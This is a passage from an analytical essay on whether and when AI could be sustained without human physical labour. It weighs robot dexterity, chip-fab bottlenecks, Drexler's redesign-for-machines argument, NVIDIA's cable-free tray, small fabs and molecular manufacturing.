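Several things could reduce the number of people needed. Many sites could wait a few days for a travelling crew, or run spare machines in the meantime. An industry that served only AI would not need most of the products a modern economy makes. Remote operation would help most, since one person could look after robots at dozens of mines without leaving home, but the robots would need bodies, and particularly hands, good enough to carry out the repairs.

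Lee treats the spread of humanoids as an early warning that his view may be wrong. If robotics advances quickly but companies build few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people still have an essential role. If companies start using humanoids in more and more jobs, he thinks automation could reach 100% after a decade or so.

### Touch

Lee also doubts that the humanoids now on sale can handle objects nearly as well as people can, and he said some of his ideas on this probably came from Rodney Brooks. Brooks starts with the human hand in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Its hairless skin has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. The four types differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Other receptors in muscles and tendons sense stretch and force.

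Brooks illustrates the importance of feeling in the fingertips with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes about four times as long, though she can still see everything and feel forces in the rest of her hand. The videos show only one person doing one task, which she had learned with full feeling, and a robot that never had such fingertips might find another way to light a match.

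More generally, Brooks argues that before speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from enormous collections of recordings or text, engineers put that material into a form based on how people hear, see or write. Telephone engineers, for example, had already worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has an established way to record a touch, send it somewhere else and play it back. Tesla and Figure, two American companies that make humanoid robots, are instead relying on video of people's hands to train them, which Brooks thinks can't work. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it makes them when humanoids are coming.

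Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the shortage of robot training data a "100,000-year data gap", as OODA Loop's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* reports. Some roboticists want to address it by collecting much more data, while others would rely on conventional engineering, according to The Robot Report (2025). Robots may need better hands either way. *In good hands* (2024), a paper from the Swiss university EPFL, points out that steadying a slipping package takes a response within milliseconds, and argues that data and AI are not enough without a suitable hand. Brooks says that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most factory robots grip with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, or with suction cups.

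The usual reply, that other sensors could replace human touch, is stronger than it may sound. When a reader suggested infrared, ultrasound and accelerometers in the comments on his essay, Brooks answered that he was not arguing against any of those, but against relying on ordinary cameras alone. That claim is much narrower than the essay's title suggests. Ted Adelson, a vision scientist at MIT, has put a small camera inside a robot's finger to film the soft skin deforming as the finger presses on things. In a 2022 interview with MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he said such fingers detect much finer detail than human ones, though the optics limit their size and shape. So engineers can measure touch well, but they still have to build those sensors into a durable hand and then record touch data across a great many tasks.

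Robots have also improved faster than Brooks's essay might suggest. To show how far they had to go, he cited a list of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, compiled by his colleague Benjie Holson. According to Understanding AI, the American start-up Physical Intelligence had a robot do ten of them three and a half months after Holson published the list. The robot succeeded only 52% of the time and was usually 4 to 10 times slower than a person. Learning to turn a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of training data. In August 2026 two other companies, Generalist and Skild AI, announced models that can learn a new task from a single demonstration. If that holds up outside their laboratories, data will be much less of an obstacle for short tasks that a camera can see. It would help less with work done by feel, such as when a technician reaches behind a pump.

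### People directed by AI

Cotra asked Lee about one of her weaker milestones, an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people who wear head cameras and get instructions through earpieces. He agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people put up with it, though he hoped they wouldn't. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people.

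Cotra and Lee were partly counting different things. Cotra explained that she meant millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee still said that thousands of people would be too few, because of the mines and telephone poles, though he didn't know whether it would take millions or hundreds of millions. An AI advising workers through an earpiece can reduce the need for training, provided it has the right advice to give, which is doubtful for skills that nobody has written down. Even if one AI system could advise a thousand sites at once, each site would still need someone there to do the physical work.

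Forethought has tried to estimate how much more people could produce under AI direction. It multiplies three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | People whose office jobs AI has taken switch to manual work |

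The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note and says it is uncertain how large the gains might be.

Multiplying the three factors assumes that each gain comes in full on top of the others. That is unlikely, because top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers, so the first two rows overlap. They may also own better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Doubling the number of workers adds little where machines set the pace, as they do in a fab. Even if output grew with the workforce to the power of 0.6, twice as many people would produce only about 1.5 times as much. Errors in the factors also multiply, so if each is a third too high, the correct total is about 5, not 12.

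Even if taken at face value, the estimate fits Lee's numbers better than Cotra's. Adding manual workers doesn't reduce the number of people needed, so only the first two gains matter here, and together they would let one person do the work of six. If AI now depends on 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, it would still depend on five million after those gains. Cutting that to a few thousand would take robots that could do almost all of the physical work.

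## The view that robots would barely speed up chip production

In an online essay, an engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States supposes that, from tomorrow, AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available. Even then, the engineer thinks, the world's chip capacity would grow by only 8.4 to 9.1% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 7%.

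### The estimate

| Capacity, in wafers | Current trend | With the AI and robots |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, per year | 7% | 8.4–9.1% |
| All chips, over three years | 23% | 27–30% |
| Leading-edge chips, per year | 14% | 16.8–18.2% |
| Leading-edge chips, over three years | 48% | 59–65% |

The current trend matches a forecast for 2024 to 2028 by SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association. Leading-edge chips here are the 7-nanometre generation and later, including AI chips. The engineer raised both growth rates by 20 to 30%. Because this increase applies to growth and not to output, leading-edge capacity after three years would be only about 8 to 11% higher than without the AI and robots. At best, the industry would reach its three-year target eight months early.

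The engineer says purpose-built machines already do everything in a leading-edge chip fab except maintenance and repair, and that even robots that did this work flawlessly might raise output by less than 1%, mostly by reducing scrap. Cotra expects robots to help by staffing more fabs. The engineer accepts that technicians are scarce but thinks training more of them is faster than building millions of robots, since the shortest courses take 8 to 10 weeks and a full qualification takes two years.

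The engineer has spent more than three years putting AI into fabs and is 70 to 80% confident about what the bottlenecks are. The 20 to 30% estimate is "ultimately a guess" and wasn't calculated from those bottlenecks. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites an industry analysis that linked AI to 3 to 5% more throughput from fab equipment in selected uses. If every fab gained 5% over three years, leading-edge growth would rise from 14% to almost 16% a year, about two-thirds of the way to the engineer's lower figure. In practice the gain would be smaller, because speeding up a machine that isn't the bottleneck adds no chips. Still, the guess is not wildly out of line with what current AI does.

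### Months in the fab

The first physical limit the engineer gives is the time a wafer spends in production. Wang, citing Semiconductor Industry Association figures for 2021, puts this at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips.

This delay holds back the first chips from a new fab and, more importantly, the results of every experiment, but it does not directly limit output. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day finishes about 1,000 a day, whether each one takes 6 weeks or 16. The slower fab has 112,000 wafers in progress instead of 42,000.

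Chips also spend much of their production time waiting to be processed. In the simulated fab of *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), ordinary batches took two to three times the theoretical minimum time. The best scheduling software cut their time by 9 to 30%, depending on the product.

Scheduling can't remove all the waiting, because keeping expensive machines busy requires queues. In the simplest model of a queue, a job that needs *p* hours on a machine spends *p*/(1 − *u*) hours there on average, where *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. At 50% use the job takes twice its minimum time, and at 90% it takes ten times. Real fabs run more smoothly than this model, but they face the same trade-off between speed and machine use. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) gives an example. Wafers travel in batches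 of 25 and wait while a lithography machine handles them one at a time. Atsuyoshi Koike of Rapidus, a Japanese chip maker, wants to process wafers singly at every step. This would be quicker but would use the machines less efficiently, so a company short of machines has little reason to do it.

### Learning yield by running wafers

The engineer's main argument is about yield. The thousands of steps in making a chip interact in ways nobody fully understands, so a change at step 50 may cause defects at step 350. The cause may be contamination, a drifting machine, uneven material or some combination, and the fab's sensors may miss the signal that would reveal it. Some faults don't appear on test wafers, only when a fab runs 1,000 wafers a day. Engineers therefore run wafers, analyse the failures, adjust the process and repeat. For the most advanced chips, this has historically taken one to two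 years, enough time for only about three to seven complete rounds, one after another.

AI mainly shortens the analysis between passes. Suppose a pass takes 16 weeks and the analysis takes four. If AI does the analysis ten times faster, the round shrinks from 20 weeks to 16.4, and the fab completes 22% more rounds a year. If the analysis had also taken 16 weeks, the gain would be about 80%. The gain depends heavily on how the time divides between passes and analysis, which the engineer doesn't say. Engineers can often learn from measurements between steps without waiting for a finished chip, and AI can help more with these shorter rounds.

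How soon a fab finds rare faults depends on how many wafers it processes a day. A fab has to process about 30,000 wafers to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one wafer in 10,000. That takes 600 days at 50 wafers a day but only 30 days at 1,000 a day.

### Building and equipping a fab

Construction takes 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and the engineer thinks AI planning could save three to six of those months. Better planning can't shorten the month or so that concrete needs to reach full strength, but a month is at most 6% of the construction time.

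Running in the equipment matters more, because some faults appear only after a machine has worked for weeks or months. But Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC used AI to compare and fine-tune machine settings, which cut the time needed to validate new tools and bring them into volume production by more than 20%.

Many of the tools also take a long time to arrive. The engineer gives a lead time of 12 to 18 months for an EUV scanner and points out that ASML's suppliers have limits of their own. The engineer puts ASML's output at about 65 scanners a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure must be the intended one, because the engineer lists an increase from 65 to more than 200 a year as something that would change their mind, and 65 a quarter would already be 260 a year.

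AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, says TSMC's forecast of the equipment it would need nearly doubled within six months, which caught suppliers unprepared. Suppliers are catching up to some extent. Worldwide sales of chip-making equipment were 45% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (SEMI, 2026), though sales are measured in dollars, so some of the rise may reflect more expensive machines.

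### What three years can show

Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, which should start production in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, even for the most experienced builder of such plants. Most of the capacity due to open in the next two years must therefore already be under construction or on order, so AI that arrived tomorrow could do little to increase it. The engineer's forecast ends at about the time a large effect would start to show.

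Suppose leading-edge capacity grew by 14% a year for two years, and then AI and robots doubled the rate to 28%. After three years capacity would be up 66%, close to the top of the engineer's range. After ten years it would be 9.4 times today's level, compared with 5.3 times at a steady 18.2% and 3.7 times at a steady 14%. The engineer could be right about the next three years even if robots later transformed the industry, so the estimate doesn't conflict much with forecasts for the 2030s.

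The effect would also be hard to detect against the growth already expected. SEMI forecast in 2025 that leading-edge capacity would rise from 982,000 wafers a month that year to 1.16 million in 2026, an 18% increase without any of the AI or robots the engineer imagines.

### More experiments and better simulation

One reply to the argument about yield is that a company with tireless AI researchers could try many process changes at once. TSMC has come close to testing this with N2, its newest process, which it planned to start mass-producing in five fab phases (sections of a fab that open separately) within the first year. Tom's Hardware suggests that this may speed up learning, because each phase produces its own data on defects and TSMC can copy a fix to every phase.

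*TSMC Symposium* (Brown, 2026) reports that N2's yield is higher than its predecessor N3's was at the same point. The parallel start can't fully explain this, because N2 already had fewer defects two quarters before mass production than earlier processes had at that stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (April 2025).

Parallel work helps most with rare faults, because five fabs process 30,000 wafers five times as fast as one. It helps less when the result of one experiment determines which experiment to do next. Twenty settings with two options each allow about a million combinations, far too many to try at once, so engineers have to use the results of one round to choose the next. Experiments also take up machine time that could go to making chips for sale. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress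 in general depends partly on how quickly technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. If that limit rises slowly, automated research may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. In a fab, the limit depends largely on the number of machines.

Better simulation could reduce the number of rounds. The engineer would reconsider if AI could predict yield without running wafers, but thinks this would take an almost perfect simulation of physics at the nanometre scale. However, a less accurate simulator would still help. If it ruled out half the bad ideas, it would save months, even if engineers still had to check the remaining ideas on real wafers.

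Fab data are much less suitable for training predictive models than the data behind AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that optimists cite. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures and now predicts the shapes of far more proteins than anyone could measure. *Explainable AutoML (xAutoML) with adaptive modeling for yield enhancement* (2024) lists the problems with fab data: fabs almost never have complete measurements for every step, the process drifts over time, sensors drop readings, and failures are scarce. In one flash memory dataset, only about 2% of dies had failed.

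Faster computing alone has a limited effect on the speed of chip production. Wang notes that NVIDIA, TSMC and the software company Synopsys made some calculations for lithography masks 40 to 60 times faster, without a corresponding increase in how fast wafers move through a fab. Wang sees more promise in avoiding repeat runs. In a 2024 industry survey, only 14% of chip projects worked on the first attempt. Catching a design error before production avoids a repeat pass through the fab, so customers could get working chips months earlier even if the fab processed no more wafers.

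### More fabs at once

The physical limits affect how long each fab takes to build, but they don't limit how many can be built at once. Concrete takes a month to cure whether a company is building at one site or twenty. If every fab takes two years to build, a company that starts twice as many adds twice as much capacity two years later.

TSMC has done roughly this, going from about four fab phases a year to building or converting nine, according to Tom's Hardware. The nine appear to include packaging plants, since Brown counts 18 current projects, five of them for packaging. Worldwide, 13 new 300-millimetre wafer fabs or production lines will start operating in 2026 and 23 in 2027, according to SEMI figures in Link Magazine's *Investeringen chipfabrieken*. TSMC is also expanding its combined capacity for N3 and the older N5 process by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. That is faster than anything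 in the engineer's forecast, though one company's newest processes naturally grow faster than the industry as a whole.

Spending data support the engineer more than these building plans do. In October 2025, SEMI expected chip makers to spend $374 billion on equipment for 300-millimetre fabs from 2026 to 2028, Circuits Assembly reported. The growth rates in SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) imply about $515 billion for the same three years, or 38% more. Yet the forecast for capacity growth has hardly changed. SEMI's 2025 forecast was 7% a year, and the forecast is now 7% for 2026 and about 8% a year after that. Newer chips need more equipment per wafer, and some of the machines will not be in production until later. Even so, a large increase in spending seems to buy only a small increase in wafers within a few years.

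However, the supply of AI chips can grow faster than total wafer capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expects its wafer shipments for AI accelerators to rise elevenfold between 2022 and 2026, or over 80% a year. Such fast growth is possible because AI chips started as a small share of production and could take capacity from other products. It has to slow once most of the suitable fabs are making AI chips.

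### Slow growth without people

Even if the engineer is right about speed, AI could still become self-sufficient, because an industry that grew by 7% a year without people would easily meet Cotra's definition. The engineer also thinks humanoid robots are extremely unlikely within ten years through ordinary human research, but that is a separate judgement, based largely on a robotics professor's views.

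The physical limits do make Cotra's dates harder to meet. Her medians for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart, which is only enough time for six to nine consecutive production runs of advanced wafers. The engineer expects fabs to demand at least months of testing before they trust humanoids with their equipment, since a robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses. Fabs could test robots on many machines at once, but they would still have to wait for finished chips to find out whether the robots had caused damage that the fabs' instruments didn't detect.

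## The view that products and factories should be redesigned for machines

Most of the disagreements so far are about how soon robots could do the tasks that people do now. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for proposing factories that build things molecule by molecule, thinks manufacturers can eliminate many of those tasks instead. In *Toward deep automation*, he argues that AI will transform production mainly by designing products and machines to suit each other. If he is right, robots don't need hands as good as ours, because engineers can design products and machines that avoid most of the tasks requiring such hands.

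### Chains of simple machines

Drexler calls humanoid robots needlessly costly, clumsy and slow for factory work. He cites a robot hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and training. He accepts that humanoids may be useful in places built for people. But simpler machines already do most factory work, and he expects that to continue.

Drexler's main calculation compares two ways of making a product that takes 1,000 motions. A manufacturer could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots and have each one build whole products, or it could pass the products along a chain of 1,000 devices that each make one motion. He supposes that a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. The chain then produces ten times as much as the robots for a hundredth of the price, so each dollar spent on equipment yields 1,000 times as much output.

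This advantage depends on production volume. By Drexler's figures, the chain costs as much as ten robots. If a robot takes three seconds per motion, ten robots make about 105,000 products a year, while the chain can make about 105 million. A manufacturer that needs fewer than 105,000 a year would spend less on robots than on the chain, even before counting the cost of designing it. Phones sell in far larger numbers, but ASML makes only dozens of EUV scanners a year.

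A long chain is also easily stopped by a single fault. If each of the 1,000 devices works 99.9% of the time, faults are independent and there is no stock between stations, the whole chain runs only 37% of the time. With the same reliability, the robots, which work in parallel, would lose only 0.1% of their output. Real production lines keep some stock between stations so that one fault doesn't stop everything, but a person or machine still has to clear the jam. Drexler's essay doesn't discuss repair.

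Drexler's answer to the problem of volume is to automate design. Special-purpose machines are expensive partly because people have to design them, and he expects AI to take over much of that work. Computer-controlled cutting machines and 3D printers can already make one-off parts with little labour if the design suits them. AI could therefore design a product, the machines that make it, and the parts of those machines to fit existing tools, which Drexler calls automating the process of automation.

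In March 2025 he added an example from a BBC report on a Chinese company that makes a chess-playing robot. The robot's arm would have pushed the price up to about $40,000, but the company's founder said that using AI for some of the engineering had brought the cost down to $1,000. We can't tell how much of that drop came from AI rather than ordinary redesign, and an arm that moves chess pieces is very different from factory equipment.

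Somebody still has to assemble the special-purpose machines. Drexler considers this one of the hardest jobs to automate but also one of the least important, because it comes up rarely, and he is content to rely on people where necessary. That makes sense if the aim is cheap goods, but not if the aim is self-sufficient AI, because a job that comes up once a year can still halt production if no machine can do it. Drexler's argument therefore supports a large fall in the labour needed per product, but he gives no date by which people would no longer be needed.

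He also wants to redesign work outside factories. Manufacturers could design solar panels for machines to install, and make wind turbines in parts that smart cranes could assemble. This partly answers Lee, who expects scattered work such as mining and cable repair to need people for a long time. However, it applies mainly to new installations. Today's telephone poles and crawl spaces were not designed for machines, so their owners would have to rebuild them first.

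### The Vera Rubin tray

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin compute tray is a good test of the idea because its predecessor did the same job with many cables. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin* that cables were the major point of failure in assembling the older trays. Huang said the old tray had 43 cables and the new one has none, in remarks that Tom's Hardware quoted in January 2026.

The new tray has ten modules. One is a circuit board called the midplane, which stands upright across the middle of the tray. Two modules carrying the processors plug into one side of it, and seven smaller ones for networking, power and management plug into the other. NVIDIA said it made the change to speed up assembly and make servicing easier. Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* explains that a manifold in the middle of the tray does a similar job to the midplane for the cooling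 liquid, replacing many separate connections.

A cable bends, so a robot has to find its end, turn it the right way and keep the rest of it clear. With a rigid module, the robot only has to slide it straight into a connector whose position it already knows. There are also fewer connections to get wrong. If a robot made each connection correctly 95% of the time, it would get all 43 cables right on only 11% of trays, counting each cable as one connection, and all nine modules right on 63%. That is still far too low for a factory, but it is much easier to reach 99.9% with a rigid part than with a loose cable. NVIDIA and Foxconn have also tried robots on the older, cabled trays, as Focus Taiwan reported, but they no longer have to solve the cable problem for the new product.

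Some of the difficulty has moved to the factories that make the parts. When several rigid connectors have to line up at once, small errors matter more because no slack cable absorbs them. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said that Vera Rubin's requirements called for machining accurate to less than a micrometre, according to UDN's *鴻海董座劉揚偉：輝達VR平台高精密度的秘訣…AI機櫃周產達2千個* (2026). This is the kind of exchange Drexler recommends, since it replaces cable handling, which robots do badly, with precise machining, which machine tools do well.

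Customers lose some choice. NVIDIA offered two rack configurations in the previous generation but offers only one in this generation, and Chu and colleagues expect the big cloud companies to have much less scope for changes, although most will still swap in their own networking module. NVIDIA has also kept the outer dimensions, power supply and cooling the same across its current family of racks. This should let suppliers reuse some of their equipment when the chips change, which happens every year or two.

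NVIDIA also plans to remove the remaining copper cables from the rack's spine. Its next rack design, Kyber, turns the trays on their sides like books on a shelf and connects them through another midplane. NVIDIA said in October 2025 that Kyber would be ready by 2027.

### One minute, five minutes or twenty

NVIDIA and Foxconn both report that tray assembly has become much faster, but they give different figures. The table below combines Huang's remarks in Tom's Hardware, an NVIDIA post, and two statements by Liu, one reported by Taiwan News and the other by UDN.

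| Source of the figure | Date | Time before | Time now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | January 2026 | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| NVIDIA | mid-2026 | "hours" | 1 minute |
| Liu | mid-2026 | not given | 1 tray a minute, "without human intervention" |
| Liu | 30 October 2026 | 2 hours | 20 minutes |

All four figures refer to a compute tray. Taiwan News, relaying a report by Nikkei Asia, applied Huang's five minutes to a whole rack, but Huang said "this node", and Chu and colleagues also take him to mean the tray. The difference is large because a rack holds 18 compute trays, nine switch trays (which carry data between the processors), and power and cooling equipment.

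The times could all be correct if they measure different things. A line with 20 trays in progress at once can finish one every minute even if each tray spends 20 minutes on it. If each tray took five minutes, the line would need only five trays in progress. The figures may also come from different lines or cover different amounts of testing. "One a minute" measures the line's output, so it doesn't show that robots assemble a tray in 60 seconds.

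A line running nonstop at that rate would make 10,080 trays a week, enough for 560 racks. Liu said that Foxconn can now build 2,000 AI racks a week. If these were all Vera Rubin racks, about four such lines could supply all their compute trays. That would be nearly two million trays a year, well above the volume at which special equipment pays for itself in Drexler's example.

NVIDIA's phrase "100% automated" likewise refers only to the step in which robot arms put the tray together. UDN applied it to the whole rack. Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys built the first of these racks, for Microsoft. The phrase doesn't cover making the ten modules, building the switch trays, or fitting everything into a rack and testing it. The electronics industry numbers the stages of making a server from L1, for basic parts, to L12, for complete groups of racks. Liu said Foxconn does L1 to L5 in Taiwan and Vietnam,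 L6 and L10 at two sites in Taiwan, and L11 and L12 in the United States and Mexico. Finished trays are L10 and finished racks are L11, so the fully automated step is part of one of the twelve stages.

Even for that step, "without human intervention" describes only normal running. It leaves open who brings the modules to the line, restarts a stopped arm, or deals with a tray that fails its test.

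### Data centres built in containers

Once racks are built, technicians in the data centre connect them to each other and to power and cooling. In October 2026 NVIDIA announced DSX POD, a design for complete AI data centres inside modular containers, which its partners plan to deliver in early 2027. NVIDIA expects the containers to cut deployment from six months to as little as 14 days. This forecast applies only to sites that already have power, cooling and network connections.

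NVIDIA's partners, including Foxconn, Dell, Lenovo, Wistron and Schneider Electric, connect the racks, install the wiring and pipes, and test the whole system before it leaves the factory. EconoTimes' *Foxconn Puts Factory Integration at Center of AI Infrastructure Push* (2026) reported that Foxconn promoted this service at its technology event in Taipei that month. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't mention robots. NVIDIA promises less specialised labour at the site, but much of that labour moves to the partners' factories, and the 14 days doesn't include the time spent there. Part of the gain comes from having one crew prepare the site while another fills the containers.

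Moving the work into a factory could still make it easier to automate. Suppose 100 sites each install one data centre a year. None of them could justify a machine for bending and fitting cooling pipes, but a factory that builds all 100 might. The factory would also need fewer people on standby, because one repair crew could look after every station. Lee argues that scattered work needs far more people than its share of the total work would imply. This suggests that bringing work together should reduce the number of people needed by more than speeding it up would. People would still have to prepare the sites and lay power lines to them.

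### The Proprinter

IBM had a similar experience in the 1980s, which shows that redesigning a product for robots can remove the need for them. IBM had been selling printers made by Epson, a Japanese company, for use with its personal computers. It wanted to build its own in the United States and planned to have robots assemble them. Robots of the time could lower a part into place much more reliably than they could stretch a spring or start a screw. So the engineers combined parts, eliminated most separate fasteners, and made the pieces snap together.

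The result was the Proprinter, which went on sale in 1985. It had fewer than half as many parts as the Epson printer, though accounts differ on the exact number, partly because people count parts in different ways. Assembly took about three minutes instead of about half an hour. IBM built a highly automated plant for it in Charlotte, North Carolina, but people could also snap the printer together by hand in a few minutes. The Proprinter became a standard example in engineering courses, which often used it to teach that the robots had been hard to justify.

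If a worker cost $20 an hour, assembling the old printer by hand cost $10 and the redesigned one $1. The redesign saved $9 without any robots. Robots could save at most another $1, minus their own cost, so a company that only wanted to save money would stop after the redesign.

The maker of an AI server has better reasons to automate the work that remains after a redesign. A GB300 rack costs $4 million and has 18 compute trays, so each tray accounts for roughly $200,000, and even two hours of a technician's wages is a tiny part of that. Damaged trays and late deliveries cost much more. If robots make fewer mistakes or can keep up with demand when trained workers are scarce, they are worth buying even though they save little in wages. Most products in the supply chain are more like the printer, though. Their makers could well redesign them, cut the labour by nine-tenths and leave the rest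 to people indefinitely, even though a robot could then do it.

### Small fabs and coarser chips

Some engineers want to redesign the chip factory by making it small. The best-developed attempt is Minimal Fab, a project led by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Its machines are about 30 centimetres wide and all have the same outer shape. They process wafers half an inch (12.5 millimetres) across, each holding roughly one chip. The wafers travel between machines in sealed carriers, so the building doesn't need a cleanroom. The lithography machine draws the pattern directly on the wafer without a mask, which saves a large expense on small orders. Researchers have used the system to make working transistors, simple circuits and pressure sensors. Its promoters say a complete line costs about a thousandth as much as a large fab.

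The half-inch wafer project produces far less than a large fab, and its chips have coarser features. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has 576 times the area of a half-inch one, so matching a fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day would take 576,000 small wafers a day. The printed features are typically around a micrometre across, comparable to those of commercial chips in the late 1980s. A large AI chip of eight square centimetres wouldn't fit on the wafer, which has an area of about 1.2 square centimetres. The project's supporters want to make small batches of specialised chips, for which a large fab charges too much or takes too long, and they don't claim to compete with large fabs.

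Sam Zeloof went further by making chips in his parents' garage in New Jersey while he was a student. His first, in 2018, had six transistors, and his second, in 2021, had 100, with features of about 10 micrometres, similar to those of Intel's first microprocessor. He used second-hand laboratory equipment, and for the second chip he started with wafers to which a factory had already added the most delicate layers. He later founded Atomic Semi with Jim Keller, a veteran processor designer. The company wants to build a small fab that can turn a design into a chip quickly, and it is making its own tools. It has said little publicly about finished chips, so the garage chips are still better evidence of what a small team can do.

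Sceptics point out that older commercial fabs already make coarse chips for a few cents each, and that a small fab can't match their costs. Finer patterns are expensive to make too. An electron beam can draw very small features with fairly simple equipment, but it draws them one after another, whereas a scanner prints several square centimetres in a single sweep. A small fab also still depends on the rest of the supply chain for wafers, pure gases and the chips inside its own machines.

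Cost matters less if the question is whether a fab could run without people. When every machine is the size of a filing cabinet and has standard connections, a fairly simple robot could swap a faulty one for a spare. Repair could then happen on a bench instead of inside a crowded fab. Nobody has demonstrated this for a whole line, but it would avoid much of the reaching and working by touch that makes maintenance hard for robots. Most factory machines need motor controllers, sensors and power supplies, and coarse chips are good enough for many of these.

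Chips with one-micrometre features are much less suitable for running AI. Intel's 486 processor of 1989, a chip of this kind, had 1.2 million transistors. A Rubin GPU has 336 billion, according to NVIDIA, or 280,000 times as many. Energy would be an even bigger problem. For decades, chip designers followed a rule that dividing every dimension and the voltage by *k* divides the energy of each switching operation by *k*³. By that rule, a one-micrometre chip uses 1,000 times as much energy per operation as a 100-nanometre chip. Voltages fell more slowly than the rule assumes, but chips have improved a great deal since the 100-nanometre stage, so 1,000 is probably too low for a comparison with today's chips. A Blackwell rack draws over 100 kilowatts, according to Chu and colleagues. Doing its work with one-micrometre chips would therefore take at least 100 megawatts, the output of a small power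 station.

A production chain that made only coarse chips could pass Cotra's adequacy test for chip production, but it could not support the kind of AI population she describes unless AI systems needed far less computation than they do now. Stockpiled advanced chips could provide the missing computation until they wore out.

### Molecular and biological manufacturing

The most radical proposal is to do without fabs and build products from individual molecules. Drexler has argued for this since the 1980s, most fully in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). He describes machines a few nanometres across that would hold reactive molecules and press them into exact positions, and larger machines that would join the pieces into larger parts. Such a system could copy itself from simple chemicals and would not need human-sized robots or most of today's supply chain. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems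 might invent this kind of machine.

The argument about factories in *Toward deep automation* doesn't depend on Drexler's argument about molecules. He considers manufacturing at the limits of physics realistic, but sets it aside in the paper as a distraction. He mentions only in a footnote that atomically precise mass production would also need chains of single-motion machines.

Experimenters have moved atoms one at a time. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's initials, and in 2012 a group at the University of New South Wales made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom placed in silicon. Both experiments were slow and used large laboratory instruments. A milligram of carbon contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms, and a machine placing one atom a second would need more than a trillion years to assemble it. Molecular manufacturing would therefore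 need vast numbers of tiny machines working in parallel, and nobody has built such a machine.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that nobody could build the molecular assemblers Eric Drexler had proposed. He wrote that a machine would have to guide many neighbouring atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that there is no room for that many "fingers". The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the machine couldn't release them. In a published exchange in 2003, Drexler replied that his designs use one reactive molecule on the end of a mechanical arm instead of fingers. He cited the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, as proof that molecular machines can build to instructions. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as crystalline silicon.

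Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was criticizing a design that Drexler hadn't proposed, but that doesn't show that Drexler's machine would work. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006 and found that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems would be, so it recommended experiments. Better AI may help with the design, and software can already design new proteins, which Drexler suggested in 1981 as the first tools for building more capable machines. Someone would still have to make and test each generation of tools before using it to build the next.

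Biology offers a route that already works for some products. A bacterium can copy itself in about an hour from sugar and salts, which no factory can do. Since 2006 researchers have been able to fold DNA into chosen shapes about 100 nanometres across, and in 2020 they used DNA to line up carbon nanotubes as little as 10 nanometres apart and made transistors from such arrays. The DNA controlled the spacing, but the researchers made the nanotubes separately and added the metal contacts with ordinary chip-making equipment. Errors are also common by the standards of chip factories, which must put nearly all of a processor's billions of transistors in the right place. So far these methods could replace a few steps in a chip factory, and people or conventional machines would have to do the rest.

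## What people still do in a chip factory

Chip makers have already redesigned one job in the way Drexler recommends. They agreed on a standard box for carrying wafers and a standard port where the box meets each machine, so fairly simple machines can carry the wafers. Full automation of this work has advanced since the first fabs for 300-millimetre wafers opened around 2000, according to Hirabara (2026), *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters*.

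Nobody needs to be in the room as wafers move between machines and are processed. Each batch travels in a sealed carrier called a front-opening unified pod, or FOUP. A ceiling hoist lowers the pod onto a shelf at the front of a machine. The machine opens the pod's door, and a small robot inside takes out the wafers one at a time without exposing them to the room's air. When the machine has finished, a hoist collects the pod. Software called a manufacturing execution system decides which batch goes to which machine next, a task known as dispatching. It also sends the machine the right settings and records each batch's history, according to *Automation And Control*, a set of study notes from Learn Semis.

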